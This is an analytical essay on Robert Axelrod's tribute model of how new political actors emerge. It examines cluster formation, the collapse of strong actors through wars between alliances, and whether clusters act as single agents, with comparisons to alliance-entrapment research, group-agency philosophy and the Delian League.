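A 10% tie helps a pair but doesn't guarantee their success. In a real run, the starting wealths differ by up to 200, so a contribution of 40 often won't change who is stronger. One partner might also attack the other, which would end the tie at once.

It also matters that the two were neighbours. The online program starts with a tie between actors 3 and 5, which have actor 4 between them. Under the contiguity rule, that tie would have no effect until actor 4 became committed to one of the two.

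Axelrod also tried excluding one actor from commitments, and it did very poorly. It always fought alone and could make demands only of its two neighbours, while the other actors had allies and could make demands of actors further away. In the reverse case, only one actor could form commitments with the others, who could form none among themselves, and it did very well.

In the reverse case, the other nine actors could support the favoured actor but never became committed to each other, so no cluster of three or more could have formed. An actor can therefore do well with supporters who have no ties among themselves. In the standard model, supporters do acquire such ties because they keep fighting on the same side.

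### What tribute adds

Once clusters exist, tribute also makes one member much richer than the rest. In the main runs, the strongest member of a cluster typically grew by collecting tribute from the others. The others each gained 20 at every harvest, and the strongest member took the money before they could become strong.

The scoring rule tends to rotate these payments among members, though nobody planned it that way. Suppose the strongest member has 5,000 and three others have 250, 200 and 150. The member with 250 has the highest score, so it pays first and is left with nothing. On the next turn, the member with 200 is the most attractive target. Axelrod pointed out that this rotation keeps any one target from growing very strong.

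The rules limit an actor's tribute income to an average of 75 a year, however rich it is, because it gets an average of 0.3 turns a year and can collect at most 250 each time. This is slightly less than four actors harvest together. The strongest member of a cluster of four can therefore take everything the other three harvest, but in a cluster of six the other five harvest 100 a year, which is more than the strongest can take.

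The surplus allows a second member of a cluster to become strong. In population 3, actor 7 was the strongest member of a cluster of actors 4 to 8, but after year 100 actor 5 also grew rich. According to Axelrod, this happens when a weak member escapes demands long enough to start making demands of still weaker members. If it then gets enough turns, it becomes so wealthy that the strongest member no longer finds it worth challenging.

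The scoring rule makes this protection surprisingly strong. Suppose the strongest member has a wealth of 10,000, a rising member has 5,000, a poor one has 150, and everyone else stays neutral. The rising member would pay the full 250 to avoid a fight, but its vulnerability is only 0.5, so it scores 125. The poor member scores about 148. The strongest member therefore takes 150 from the poor one and leaves the rising one alone.

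Without tribute, wealth can't move from one actor to another. The always-fight variation still produced great inequality, but between the two clusters. Each fight widens the gap between the sides, and the losing side can't buy peace. In the alliance model of Gavrilets and colleagues, members of the same alliance had very similar success, which was only weakly related to how well each could fight. Part of that equality comes from measuring success in a way that divides each victory equally among the winners. Still, the contrast with the tribute model suggests that extortion does more to explain why a cluster has a dominant member than why the cluster exists. Explaining dominance is important here because Axelrod wanted to model empires rather than groups of equals.

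### Five runs, five histories

The early growth of clusters followed a common pattern, with weak ties between neighbours followed by two clusters. What happened afterwards varied widely. Axelrod described three of the five populations in some detail:

| Population | Wealthy actors | Fights | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Many at first, then fewer, then a resurgence in the last 100 years | Collapse around year 900 |
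| 2 | 4 | None after year 200 | Steady growth |
| 3 | 2 | Uneven | Several moderate declines |

Populations 4 and 5 had still other combinations. All fifty actors followed the same rules, so the differences came entirely from the starting wealths and the random order of turns.

Population 2's wealth grew steadily after year 200 because there were no more fights to destroy it. Harvests of 200 a year must have added 160,000 to the total over the remaining 800 years.

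Across all five populations, 14 of the 50 actors ended with more than 10,000 in wealth, Axelrod's standard for success. This is a modest standard, since an isolated actor would have collected 20,000 from harvests.

Starting rich did not seem to help actors succeed. Of the 14 successful actors, seven had started with more than the average wealth and seven with less. Axelrod gave two reasons for this: wealth makes an actor a lucrative target, and it makes an actor overconfident.

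The point about overconfidence is convincing because a rich actor is more likely to have poorer neighbours, so it makes more of the costly early demands that every target refuses. A poor actor between two richer neighbours makes none and avoids these losses, though it may still lose wealth when others attack it.

The point about lucrative targets applies less to the opening years, when demanders following the scoring rule choose their poorer neighbours. Wealth attracts demands only after some actors have become very poor. For example, a lone demander with a wealth of 500 would give a neighbour with 400 a score of 50 and a neighbour with 50 a score of 45.

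A simpler explanation is that the starting differences are small. One actor can start with at most 200 more in wealth than another, which is less than one full tribute payment. A few well-timed turns, like those of actor 5 in population 1, can easily outweigh that difference.

Fourteen successful actors are also too few to rule out a real advantage. Even if two-thirds of successful actors over many runs had started with above-average wealth, a sample of 14 would include seven or fewer who started that way about 15% of the time, assuming independent outcomes. The runs support only the claim that, among actors starting with between 300 and 500, any advantage from starting rich is too small to show up in five populations. This is narrower than Axelrod's conclusion that initial wealth does not "even predict success".

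## Why do strong actors and stable clusters break down?

Actor 5, whose early demands built the first alliance in population 1, became the richest actor in that run. Soon after year 900, actor 5 and the other two rich actors, 2 and 4, suddenly lost much of their wealth. Axelrod traced the collapse to a quarrel none of the three had started.

In year 911, actor 10 demanded tribute from actor 9, which refused. All ten actors joined the fight, with actors 5 to 9 on one side and actors 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the other. Actor 5 was only 10% committed to actor 9, but it had no commitment to actor 10, and under the joining rule any difference in commitment is enough for an actor to take a side. Actor 5 was at the far end of a chain of allies, so it could take part only because actors 6, 7 and 8 did. It fought against actors 3 and 4, which had been on its side in year 14.

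Actor 5 lost little at first because it contributed only 10% of its wealth. If the two sides were about equally strong, each participant lost a quarter of its contribution, so actor 5 lost 2.5% of its wealth. Later that year actor 9 attacked actor 10, and actor 5 contributed 20%. Five more general wars followed in years 915 to 918, with different demanders and targets but the same two sides. Each war raised the commitment between allies by up to 10 points, so they put more of their wealth at risk in the next one.

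If actor 5's contribution rose by 10 percentage points in each of the seven wars, and the sides stayed equal, it would have lost 17.5% of its wealth in the last war and about 53% in all. This is a rough estimate, because its contribution depended on who led its side. According to Axelrod, the series of fights destroyed more than three-quarters of the population's wealth. Recovery is slow because the ten actors' harvests together add 200 a year, so replacing every 10,000 destroyed takes 50 years.

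Only one of the five main runs had a collapse on this scale. Five runs are too few to show how common such collapses are, since this result is statistically compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%.

### When does support lead to war?

Axelrod attributed these breakdowns to weak actors dragging the strongest one into their fights. They can do this because a target ignores its allies' losses when it decides whether to fight. An ally absorbs part of the damage, so the target loses less than it would if it fought alone.

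Suppose a demander with 2,000 has no allies and no better target than an actor with 500. The target has one possible ally, which has 5,000 and no commitment to the demander. The outcome depends on how committed the ally is to the target:

| Ally's commitment | Strength of target's side | Target's loss if it fights | What happens | Ally's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | Target pays 250 | 0 |
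| 10% | 1,000 | 250 | Target pays 250 | 0 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 167 | Target fights | 333 |
| 30% | 2,000 | – | No demand | 0 |

At 20% support, the target loses 83 less by fighting than by paying the tribute of 250, but its ally loses 333 and the demander loses 375. If the target had counted its ally's losses as well as its own, it would have paid, because their combined loss from fighting is 500. At 30%, the two sides are equally strong, so the demander leaves the target alone. The ally therefore does worse at 20% than it would with either lower or higher support.

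The danger at 20% belongs to this example and is not a general law. The rules do imply a more general condition, however. A target with 250 or more refuses to pay when:

strength of target's side ÷ strength of demander's side > target's wealth ÷ 1,000

For a poorer target, the right-hand side is always 0.25. The demander makes a demand only if the left-hand side is less than 1. In the example, the target has 500, so war occurs only if the target's side has between half and all of the demander's strength.

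An actor with 1,000 or more therefore never refuses a demand, whether or not it has allies, so every war under the standard rules starts with a demand on an actor with less than 1,000. By Axelrod's account, actors 9 and 10 each refused a demand from the other in year 911, so each must have had less than 1,000 when it refused. The wars that ruined the richest actors in population 1 began between two of the poorer actors.

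In the example, a single war removes the danger by raising the ally's commitment to 30%, which gives the target's side about 1,733 against the demander's 1,625. In population 1, rising commitment did not deter further wars because it rose on both sides. As actor 5 became more committed to its allies, actors 2 and 4 became more committed to theirs. A demander considers only the relative strength of the two sides, so both sides can become fully committed without either being safe from attack.

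A simplified calculation shows how destructive wars between clusters can be. Suppose the members of each of two clusters are fully committed to each other and have no ties to the other cluster. The weaker cluster has 90% of the stronger one's wealth, and the stronger one keeps demanding tribute from members of the weaker one that have 250 or less. These targets refuse until their cluster has less than a quarter of the other's wealth, which takes five wars. Each war destroys a quarter of the two clusters' remaining wealth, so five wars destroy 76% of it. If the weaker cluster starts with only half the stronger one's wealth, it takes two wars, which destroy 44%. Clusters of nearly equal strength therefore do the most damage, because the weaker one keeps refusing for longer.

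### A rival inside the cluster

A strong actor can also lose its dominance without a war if a second member of its cluster grows rich, as actor 5 did in population 3. The second member has to be lucky enough to escape demands, but this is fairly common because the order of turns is random. An actor has about a 4% chance of getting no turn in a given ten years, but over 1,000 years it will typically have about a dozen gaps at least that long. During each such gap in the strong actor's turns, every weak member of its cluster can add 200 from harvests.

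Once a member has grown, its safety depends on how much the others have. If the strongest member has 10,000 and a poor one has 150, the strongest would rather demand tribute from the poor one than from any rival with more than about 4,100. If the poorest members have only one harvest of 20 each, the strongest would rather target a rival with anything up to about 9,200. To be safe, a rival therefore needs wealth of its own and other members with enough to be worth targeting.

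When the strongest member of a cluster stops demanding tribute from a rival in the cluster, it loses that income, but the rival may still fight beside it against outsiders. A cluster can therefore lose its single centre of power without breaking up.

### Ten thousand years

Axelrod also ran the model for up to 10,000 years to see whether it would settle down, but large wars kept recurring and strong actors continued to rise and fall. He did not report how many of these runs he made or how often the wars occurred. If the single collapse in the five main runs reflects the usual rate, a 10,000-year run would have about two collapses.

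A long peace does not prove that clusters are stable. Population 2 had no fights in its last 800 years, but the rules suggest how such a peace could end. Only fights reduce commitment, while tribute always raises it, even between members of different clusters. During a long peace, an actor can therefore become fully committed to members of two clusters. It would then stay neutral in a dispute between them, and the cluster that had relied on its support could become weak enough to attack. Axelrod did not test this explanation.

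Unusually, collapses in the tribute model come mainly from wars between groups. *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models collapse from within. Factions can either put their resources into a common pool, which the model redistributes according to their power, or defect, taking a loss but gaining political standing. Cooperation makes the powerful factions more powerful, until the weak do better by defecting. In this model, a state is therefore least stable when its leaders are most powerful, and one defection can then set off others.

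Lawson and Oak found the same cycle for any number of factions above two and any valid cost of defection. Moderate randomness in the political outcomes made the collapses irregular. They listed historical cases that resemble the pattern, including the civil wars of the late Roman Republic, but did not fit the model to data.

Weak factions in Lawson and Oak's model leave when they receive too little, whereas in the tribute model each payment makes a weak actor more committed to the actor that took its wealth. This commitment removes one of the most obvious reasons for an empire to fall. A strong actor in Axelrod's model is threatened less by its victims' resentment than by their conflicts with other actors.

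### A rule that prevents the wars

Axelrod found a decision rule that served actors better than the standard one. It adds the condition that an actor never makes a demand of a target that would find it cheaper to fight than to pay. When one actor used this rule and the other nine used the standard one, it did much better than the others. When everyone else used the improved rule, a single actor that used the standard one did worse than the rest. Axelrod gave no figures for either result.

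Demanders already know enough to follow the improved rule. If all ten actors used it, they would make only demands that their targets accept, so there would be no wars. Without wars, there would be no overstretch and no collapse like the one in population 1. If only one actor used it, that actor would avoid starting futile wars, but its commitments could still draw it into wars others started.

If every actor used the rule, there would also be no fights, which are the main way clusters form. Commitment would grow only through payments, one pair at a time. Axelrod did not say whether clusters formed in these runs. In the standard model, the fights that build clusters and the fights that ruin strong actors both depend on demanders ignoring what they know.

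This makes the collapse less convincing as a general result about power. The program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site has a mode in which one actor tries a different rule, and the whole next population adopts that rule if the actor ends up richer than the average of the others. A population that learned this way would tend to replace the standard rule with the improved one, and the wars would end. The overstretch result applies to real states only if their leaders keep making demands that they could have predicted would fail. This is plausible where leaders misjudge each other's allies, but the model does not include any misjudgment.

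The program's version of the improved rule is also stricter than Axelrod's description. It allows a demand only if fighting would cost the target more than paying. A target with wealth of 250 or less can never meet this condition, because paying would take all its wealth and it cannot lose more than that by fighting. Such a target would still pay, because under its own rule it pays when the two costs are equal.

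An actor using the program's improved rule therefore waits until its targets have more than 250 and then collects the full 250. Waiting may account for part of its success. The rule would also change how clusters develop. Under the standard rule, a cluster's strongest member, with 10,000, takes 150 from a poor member and spares a rival with 5,000. Under the improved rule, it would ignore the poor member and take 250 from the rival, so a second strong member would lose its protection.

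### Is this "imperial overstretch"?

Axelrod borrowed the term "imperial overstretch" from the historian Paul Kennedy. Kennedy used it in *The United States*, a section of the final chapter of *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), for a state whose interests and obligations exceed its power to defend them all at once. Axelrod compared actor 5's losses to the decline of the Habsburgs and of Britain. He found it striking that a model built to produce new actors had also produced behaviour at the centre of a major policy debate.

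Kennedy attributed overstretch to a growing gap between old obligations and a weakening economic base. He argued that the United States of the 1980s had roughly the same obligations as 25 years earlier, but a much smaller share of the world's production and military spending. In 1985 it still had 520,000 service members abroad, more than the British Empire at its height had kept overseas in peacetime. He compared its position to Spain's around 1600 and Britain's around 1900. But he thought it unlikely that the United States would have to defend all its interests at once and without allies.

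The tribute model leaves out most of this. Every actor gets the same harvest throughout the run, so no actor's economy falls behind. Commitments use up no wealth in peacetime. An actor can be 100% committed to all nine others, and it never has to divide its wealth between fights because they happen one at a time. When Actor 5's troubles began, the commitment involved was only 10%, the smallest the model allows.

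In both the model and Kennedy's account, a strong power's past dealings can expose it to distant disputes. Kennedy noted that each American obligation had seemed justified when the country took it on. Ties in the model likewise come from payments and shared fights that had their own causes. But the process that ruined actor 5 is closer to what scholars of alliances call entrapment, in which an ally draws a state into a conflict over interests the state does not fully share.

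### Do alliances drag real states into war?

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two risks a state weighs when deciding how strongly to support an ally. Weak support may lose the ally (abandonment), while strong support may make the ally more aggressive and draw the state into its wars (entrapment). Snyder noted that a state can restrain an ally by threatening to withhold support, and that a weak or ambiguous commitment makes this easier.

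The target in Axelrod's model behaves like Snyder's emboldened ally. But a strong actor in the model cannot restrain the target, because it cannot threaten to stay out of a fight and everyone knows exactly how much it will contribute.

The evidence suggests that entrapment is rare for the United States. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948, a period in which the country had more than 60 formal allies. He found only five in which alliances had apparently drawn it in: two crises in the Taiwan Strait, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even these had other important causes. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or restrained an ally.

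Beckley acknowledged that studying only conflicts biases the sample by leaving out crises in which restraint kept the peace. The sample would also leave out any war that an ally started because American support emboldened it, but that the United States then avoided, and this gap matters more for his argument.

*Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), a review of existing research for the American policy institute RAND, reached a similar but less reassuring conclusion. It found that security ties had helped draw the United States into three wars, in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. They did so because the United States was concerned about its reputation and willing to adopt its allies' interests. The review found no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally that its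 own support had emboldened.

That missing case most resembles the worked example, in which support leads a weak actor to refuse to pay and its ally bears most of the cost. But the United States since 1948 is a poor test of the model, because the model usually has several strong actors, and Snyder argued that the dilemma is more severe with several great powers, as in the decade before 1914, than with two. Even the First World War is a disputed example of entrapment, since Snyder cited historical research suggesting that Germany had wanted the war.

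Data on many countries show that the terms of an alliance matter. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, classified 319 alliance commitments made between 1816 and 2000 by their purpose and by what obliged the allies to fight. Compellent alliances aim to force an adversary to give something up, while deterrent alliances aim to prevent it from attacking. Benson then compared how often states with and without each type entered militarised disputes:

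| Type of commitment | Number | Association with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Compellent, unconditional | 33 | Members 249% more likely to start a dispute |
| Compellent, with specific demands | 19 | No clear relationship |
| Deterrent, only if the adversary attacks | 139 | Members 18% less likely to be the target of a dispute |
| Deterrent, allowing pre-emptive force | 64 | No deterrent effect; violent attacks on members can increase |
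| Deterrent, with help uncertain | 64 | No deterrent effect |

These are associations, and states may sign unconditional pacts because they already intend to fight. The percentages are also relative, so they do not show how likely a dispute was.

Commitments in the tribute model are of the most dangerous type, in which an ally contributes the same share of its wealth whether its partner is the demander or the target. Germany and Italy made a similar commitment in the 1939 Pact of Steel, when they promised to support each other in any war. Only about a tenth of the commitments in Benson's data were of this type (unconditional and compellent). The most common type applied only if the adversary attacked. Beckley and the RAND review both found that American leaders used conditions to limit the risk of being drawn into a war.

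Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, argued that signs of an unreliable ally invite challenges but also encourage the challenged state to make concessions instead of risking war. They used a game-theoretic model and data on disputes started against members of defensive alliances. The worked example has the same pattern at 10% commitment, where the demander makes its demand and the target pays. The war at 20% requires support strong enough to make refusal worthwhile but too weak to deter the demand. Johnson and Wolford's findings suggest that this combination is less common than the fear of entrapment implies.

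Partners on both sides of an alliance can fear entrapment. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* surveyed foreign policy elites in 26 countries allied or partnered with the United States and found that they feared entrapment as much as abandonment. In the wars of population 1, actors 6, 7 and 8 also joined automatically, and each lost the same fraction of its contribution as actor 5.

If allies had helped only targets, the events of year 911 could have been different. Actors 1 to 4 would have stayed out of actor 10's attack, and actor 10, which was poor, would have faced actors 9 and 5 without help. It would probably have made no demand, and the first general war would not have started. The online program has no option for this kind of conditional support.

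## Do the clusters really behave as single actors?

In the wars that ruined actor 5, ten actors fought as two blocs, and none changed sides. An observer who saw only the battles might have counted two states, and Axelrod thought that count would be largely right. He compared the clusters with his criteria for a new political actor and concluded that they had "to a high degree all the attributes" of one.

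| Criterion | Axelrod's verdict |
|---|---|
| Little rebellion | No fights within a cluster against its strongest member |
| No independent foreign policy | Independent action only on rare occasions, when a client dragged the strongest member into trouble |
| The strong protect the weak | They did |
| Joint foreign policy | Members acted together towards outsiders, in attack and defence |
| Recognition by others | Outsiders foresaw a cluster's joint action and took it into account |

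Axelrod gave no figures for how often members acted independently or together. A more serious problem is that some of these results may follow directly from the rules, in which case observing them in a run adds little. He considered this possibility for rebellion and argued that the rules did not guarantee its absence, because several members of a cluster could have joined in attacking the strongest.

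### Could the members have rebelled?

A member of a cluster could rebel by demanding tribute from the strongest member or by refusing to pay when the strongest member demands it. Neither can lead to a fight if all the members are fully committed to each other, outsiders stay neutral, and the strongest member has at least 1,000 units of wealth.

The joining rule lets the strongest member of a cluster collect tribute from the others without facing demands from them. An actor that is equally committed to both sides stays neutral, so when one member of a cluster with equal commitments demands tribute from another, the rest stay out. A weaker member would have to make a demand of the strongest alone, and actors never make demands of a stronger side. A member that receives a demand from the strongest is also alone, and a lone target always pays a demander whose wealth is 1,000 or more.

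Uneven commitments leave more room for revolt. These examples use invented numbers, and assume that the demander and target are neighbours and that willing allies can reach the fight:

| Other members of the cluster | Demander's wealth | Target's wealth | Strength of the two sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally committed to both | 200 | 4,000 | 200 against 4,000 | No demand |
| Equally committed to both | 4,000 | 200 | 4,000 against 200 | Target pays 200 |
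| One with 1,500 is 80% committed to the target and 60% to the demander | 4,000 | 200 | 4,000 against 1,400 | Target fights |
| Two with 2,000 each are 80% committed to the demander and 60% to the target | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5,200 against 4,000 | Target pays 250 |
| One with 500 is 70% committed to the demander and 60% to the target | 600 | 900 | 950 against 900 | Target fights |

When three members combine against the one with 4,000, as Axelrod imagined, it pays rather than fights, because under the standard rules an actor with 1,000 or more never refuses a demand. The other members could extort money from it every year, and the cluster would still show no rebellion by Axelrod's measure, because he counted only fights.

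If the strongest member has less than 1,000, an attack on it can lead to a fight, but only when the two sides are close in strength. With 900, it refuses to pay only if the attackers' side is less than about 11% stronger than its own. Such fights are most likely in the early decades of a run, before anyone has grown rich.

That leaves refusal as the main way to rebel. A target refuses if its side has at least a quarter of the demander's strength, so a poor target needs a fairly rich ally that would side with it against the strongest member. In population 3, actor 5 could have been such an ally, because it grew rich in the same cluster as actor 7. If no member of that cluster ever refused actor 7, that is some evidence about how commitments develop. But Axelrod did not report how often commitments were uneven enough to make refusal possible, so we can't tell whether the members were obedient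 or had no opportunity to rebel.

Axelrod did build a check for rebellions into his program, though it is switched off in the copy on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site. It reports a potential rebellion when a demander fights a richer target to which it is fully committed. The check runs only during fights, so it would miss cases where the richer target paid. It would also miss a poor member's refusal of a demand from the strongest member, because the demander is then the richer of the two.

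### How far does the centre's control reach?

Full commitment also means that the strongest member of a cluster can demand tribute from only two of the others, its immediate neighbours. Under the contiguity rule, a neutral actor between the demander and the target blocks the demand, and members equally committed to both are neutral.

Suppose actors 8, 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3 are fully committed to each other and have no ties to anyone else, which is nearly what happened in population 2. Actor 10 can make a demand of actor 9 or actor 1, but not of actors 2, 3 or 8. But it can make a demand of actor 4, an outsider next to actor 3, because actors 1, 2 and 3 are all more committed to actor 10 than to actor 4. The strongest member of a united cluster can therefore demand tribute from outsiders more easily than from members of its own cluster who aren't its immediate neighbors.

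The rotation of tribute that Axelrod describes among a cluster's members works for distant members only while commitments are uneven. A member that is out of reach keeps its harvests, and within 50 years it has more than 1,000 units of wealth if nobody else attacks it or demands tribute. If every actor passes that level, no war can start. This may be one reason why population 2 had no fights after year 200, though Axelrod did not examine this explanation.

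### Who decides on war?

Each member of a cluster decides for itself when to make a demand, and all members get the same number of turns on average. In a cluster of five, the four weaker members therefore get four-fifths of the opportunities to start a war. When one of them makes a demand of an outsider, the others automatically join its side if they are more committed to it than to the outsider and can reach the fight.

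Axelrod seems to have counted such decisions as independent only when they got the strongest member into trouble. His American example suggests a stricter standard. The Constitution bans treaties by single states, and it also bars states from going to war without the consent of Congress unless they are invaded or in imminent danger. In the model, a single member can commit the whole cluster by making a demand, as if the governor of Georgia could commit the whole country's army by making a demand of Spain.

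A member targeted by an outsider also decides alone whether to pay, and repeated payments can make it an ally of another cluster without its partners' agreement. Such payments probably helped actor 4 change sides in population 2.

A member can't choose to stay out of a partner's war. The joint foreign policy that Axelrod observed comes from this rule. It makes members act together once a war has started, but it does not give them a common policy about which wars to start.

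### Protection by definition

Axelrod's findings that the strong protected the weak and that members fought together are nearly true by definition. At the 50% commitment that defines a cluster, members put at least half their wealth into each other's fights, unless they are at least as committed to the opponent or cannot reach the fight.

The rules did not guarantee that such sets would form when all commitments started at zero, that they would grow to include half the population, or that almost no commitments would cross the boundary between two clusters. These results concern how clusters form, and they don't provide separate evidence that a cluster, once formed, is a political actor.

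Axelrod calls this protection "paternalism", but it is also narrower than that word suggests. A strong member defends a weak one against outsiders but may itself take everything the weak one has. It also does not protect two weak members from each other when it is equally committed to both.

### Recognition without a cluster to recognise

Axelrod acknowledged that his conclusion about recognition depends on the model's assumption that everyone can anticipate the effect of current alliances. He argued that because the clusters were stable, outsiders' short-term calculations about alliances amounted to long-term recognition of the clusters.

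Nothing in the program represents a cluster. A demander works out separately which side each actor would take, and does the same calculation in the first year, before any clusters have formed. This is much like a general counting an enemy's allies, which we wouldn't describe as recognising a new state.

Recognising a state usually involves more than expecting its parts to fight together. Other governments negotiate with the central government instead of the provinces, and hold it responsible for what the provinces do. In the model, every demand is made of a single member, which alone decides whether to pay and pays only from its own wealth. One could reasonably argue that outsiders still recognise a cluster in a narrower sense if they always prepare to face the whole group, however they arrive at that forecast.

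Commitments in the model are common knowledge, so actors don't have to learn from experience who would fight for whom. Recognition would be a more interesting result if they did, because an actor that came to treat several others as a unit would then have discovered something about them.

### Wars inside the clusters

Axelrod found that the lesser members of a cluster sometimes fought each other, and said the strongest member "tolerated" these fights. The joining rule automatically keeps the strongest member neutral in them, although "tolerated" suggests it had a choice.

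Suppose two neighbours in a fully committed cluster have wealth of 200 and 120. The richer one demands tribute from the poorer one, which fights because it would lose 120 by paying but only 50 by fighting. They end up with 170 and 70. Their commitment to each other falls from 100% to 90%, so they still belong to the same cluster. It would take six such fights to bring their commitment below 50%, and each war they fought together against outsiders would reverse the drop from one fight.

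If the strongest member slightly preferred either the demander or the target, the two would not fight. With a wealth of 4,000 and a commitment of 90%, it would add 3,600 to the side it preferred. If it favoured the target, the demander would make no demand, and if it favoured the demander, the target would pay. The strongest member therefore keeps the peace within a cluster by favouring some members over others, and it no longer prevents fights when it is fully committed to everyone.

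The strongest member's demands can also make civil wars more likely, because regular tribute keeps its neighbours' wealth below 1,000, the level at which they would pay each other tribute instead of fighting.

Members of a weaker cluster have another reason to make demands on each other. Suppose there are two fully committed clusters with no ties between them. If a member of the weaker cluster made a demand on an outsider, the whole stronger cluster would defend the outsider, so the demand would have a negative score. The only possible targets are therefore inside the demander's own cluster.

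Minta Gómez counted civil wars in the 2024 rebuild, which has a hundred actors. They count as civil wars if the demander and target were at least 50% committed to each other. Any such pair meets Axelrod's definition of a cluster, although the two may belong to different larger groups. The totals cover 50 runs on a grid and 50 on a network in which every actor can reach every other, leaving out the first 500 of each run's 1,000 years:

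| | Grid | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| All fights | 196,529 | 491,220 |
| Civil wars | 168,249 (86%) | 444,188 (90%) |
| Other fights | 28,280 | 47,032 |
| Civil wars per year in each run | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| Share of all turns that led to a civil war | 20% | 54% |

These results are compatible with Axelrod's claim that there was no rebellion. He meant that nobody fought the strongest member, so the claim would still hold if the other members fought each other constantly. Minta Gómez suggested a similar explanation, that dense commitments make the strongest actors "act indifferently" and so lead to more civil wars.

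The thesis does not report how many civil wars involved a cluster's strongest member, so we cannot confirm from it that there were no rebellions. The rebuild uses the same rule for paying or fighting, so any actor with wealth of 1,000 or more would still pay when it received a demand. But in the fully connected network, the total wealth of all hundred actors averaged only about 1,900. Few strongest members could have had 1,000, so fights against them were possible.

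The high share of civil wars could arise even if partners were not especially hostile to each other, because most of an actor's neighbours on a grid are likely to be in its own cluster. If a 10-by-10 grid with joined edges splits into two equal bands, 180 of the 200 pairs of neighbours are inside a cluster. Actors that attacked their neighbours at random would then start 90% of their fights within a cluster, which is close to the 86% in the rebuild. By this rough comparison, belonging to the same cluster has little effect on whether neighbours fight.

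If the fully connected network had two clusters of equal size, only about half of all pairs would be in the same cluster. A 90% share of civil wars would then mean that partners were much more likely to fight each other than to fight outsiders. The share would be less remarkable if most pairs were at least 50% committed to each other, but Minta Gómez did not report how many were.

Even if clusters don't make their members more hostile, these results count against the claim that a cluster is one actor. Effective control over subordinates should include some ability to stop them from fighting each other. If New York and Massachusetts went to war every few years while the federal government stood aside, we would doubt that it controlled them, even if neither state ever attacked it. The ten-actor model may be more peaceful than the rebuild, as population 2 was for 800 years, but its rules provide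 no more policing than the rebuild's do.

### What would a group agent need?

Philosophers who study group agency usually require more than joint action. In a review of Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), Champagne (2012) noted that not every collective counts as an agent in their account. Much depends on how the group combines its members' attitudes and actions. For List and Pettit, an agent has beliefs about the world, has goals, and can act on its beliefs to pursue those goals. A group agent has to do this as a group.

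Combining attitudes is harder than it may seem. List and Pettit discuss a problem in which majority votes on related questions contradict each other. To adapt it to the tribute model, suppose three members of a cluster agree to make a demand of an outsider only if the outsider is both weak and rich enough to be worth threatening:

| | Is it weak? | Is it rich enough? | Make the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
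| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for the demand but rejects the demand. To be consistent, the group needs some procedure other than a majority vote on every question. It might vote only on the reasons and let the decision follow, but then it would make a demand most of its members oppose. This possibility is part of why List and Pettit think a group's attitudes can't be reduced in any simple way to those of its members.

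In Axelrod's model, the members of a cluster combine their strength but never make decisions together. All actors have the same information, and whichever one is active makes its own decision.

In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit argued that a group agent must be organised to act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice the group has constructed, for example by voting. The group can then make and honour commitments. Such a commitment is something like a promise by the whole group, unlike the commitment between two actors in the tribute model.

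A cluster can't promise an outsider peace in return for tribute. An outsider that pays one member 250 may receive a demand from another member later in the same year. The payment settles only the first demand, and no one can agree to peace on behalf of the whole cluster.

It is also hard to identify a goal that a cluster pursues. If its goal were to become rich, its members would not fight each other. The fight between the actors with 200 and 120 destroys 80 of their cluster's wealth, whereas a payment would only have moved wealth from one member to the other. The target of a demand from outside would also count the losses of all the cluster's members before refusing, but it counts only its own. The actors' simple rules explain their behaviour, and attributing goals to the cluster doesn't help to predict it.

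Clusters also lack a common treasury, since all harvests and tribute belong to individual actors. The strongest member's wealth partly serves as one, because at full commitment all of it supports any member that fights an outsider, but the cluster can't spend it on anything else. Members don't divide labour either. They all collect the same harvest and use the same rules to make demands and respond to them.

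### How biological groups suppress conflict

For his comparison with many-celled organisms, Axelrod cited the biologist Leo Buss's *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). Buss argued that such organisms had to overcome competition between their own cells. A cell line that multiplies faster than the others can benefit at the expense of the body. Many animals limit this competition by setting aside, early in development, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, so most other cells cannot pass their mutations on to offspring.

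In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry treated the origin of many-celled organisms as one of several transitions in which smaller units combined into larger ones. After many of these transitions, units that had once reproduced independently could reproduce only as part of the whole. Such groups remain vulnerable to members that benefit at the group's expense, so biologists have looked for mechanisms that limit internal conflict. Honeybee workers, for example, can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing.

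By this standard, the tribute model's clusters have not gone through a transition. Each actor gets its harvest of 20 whether or not it belongs to a cluster, so it never depends on the group for its income. The members of a fully committed cluster also stand aside when two of them fight, whereas honeybee workers interfere with each other's attempts to reproduce.

Its members' ability to survive alone should not disqualify a cluster as a single actor, because the parts of a political union can often survive outside it, as Norway did when it left its union with Sweden in 1905. Whether the cluster suppresses conflict among its members is a fairer test, because Axelrod's first criterion was effective control over subordinates.

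### How Athens turned an alliance into an empire

The Delian League shows what else can happen when an alliance with a dominant member becomes more like a single political actor. Greek cities around the Aegean formed it under Athenian leadership in 478 or 477 BC to continue the war against Persia. According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, Athens decided which allies would provide ships and which would pay money. The first assessment was 460 talents of silver a year. The allies were independent at first and met in a common council on the island of Delos, where the league kept its treasury.

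The league began with a shared treasury and a council for making joint decisions, and Axelrod's clusters never acquire either. Athens gradually took control of both. It moved the treasury to Athens, probably in 454 BC, and the council seems to have stopped meeting.

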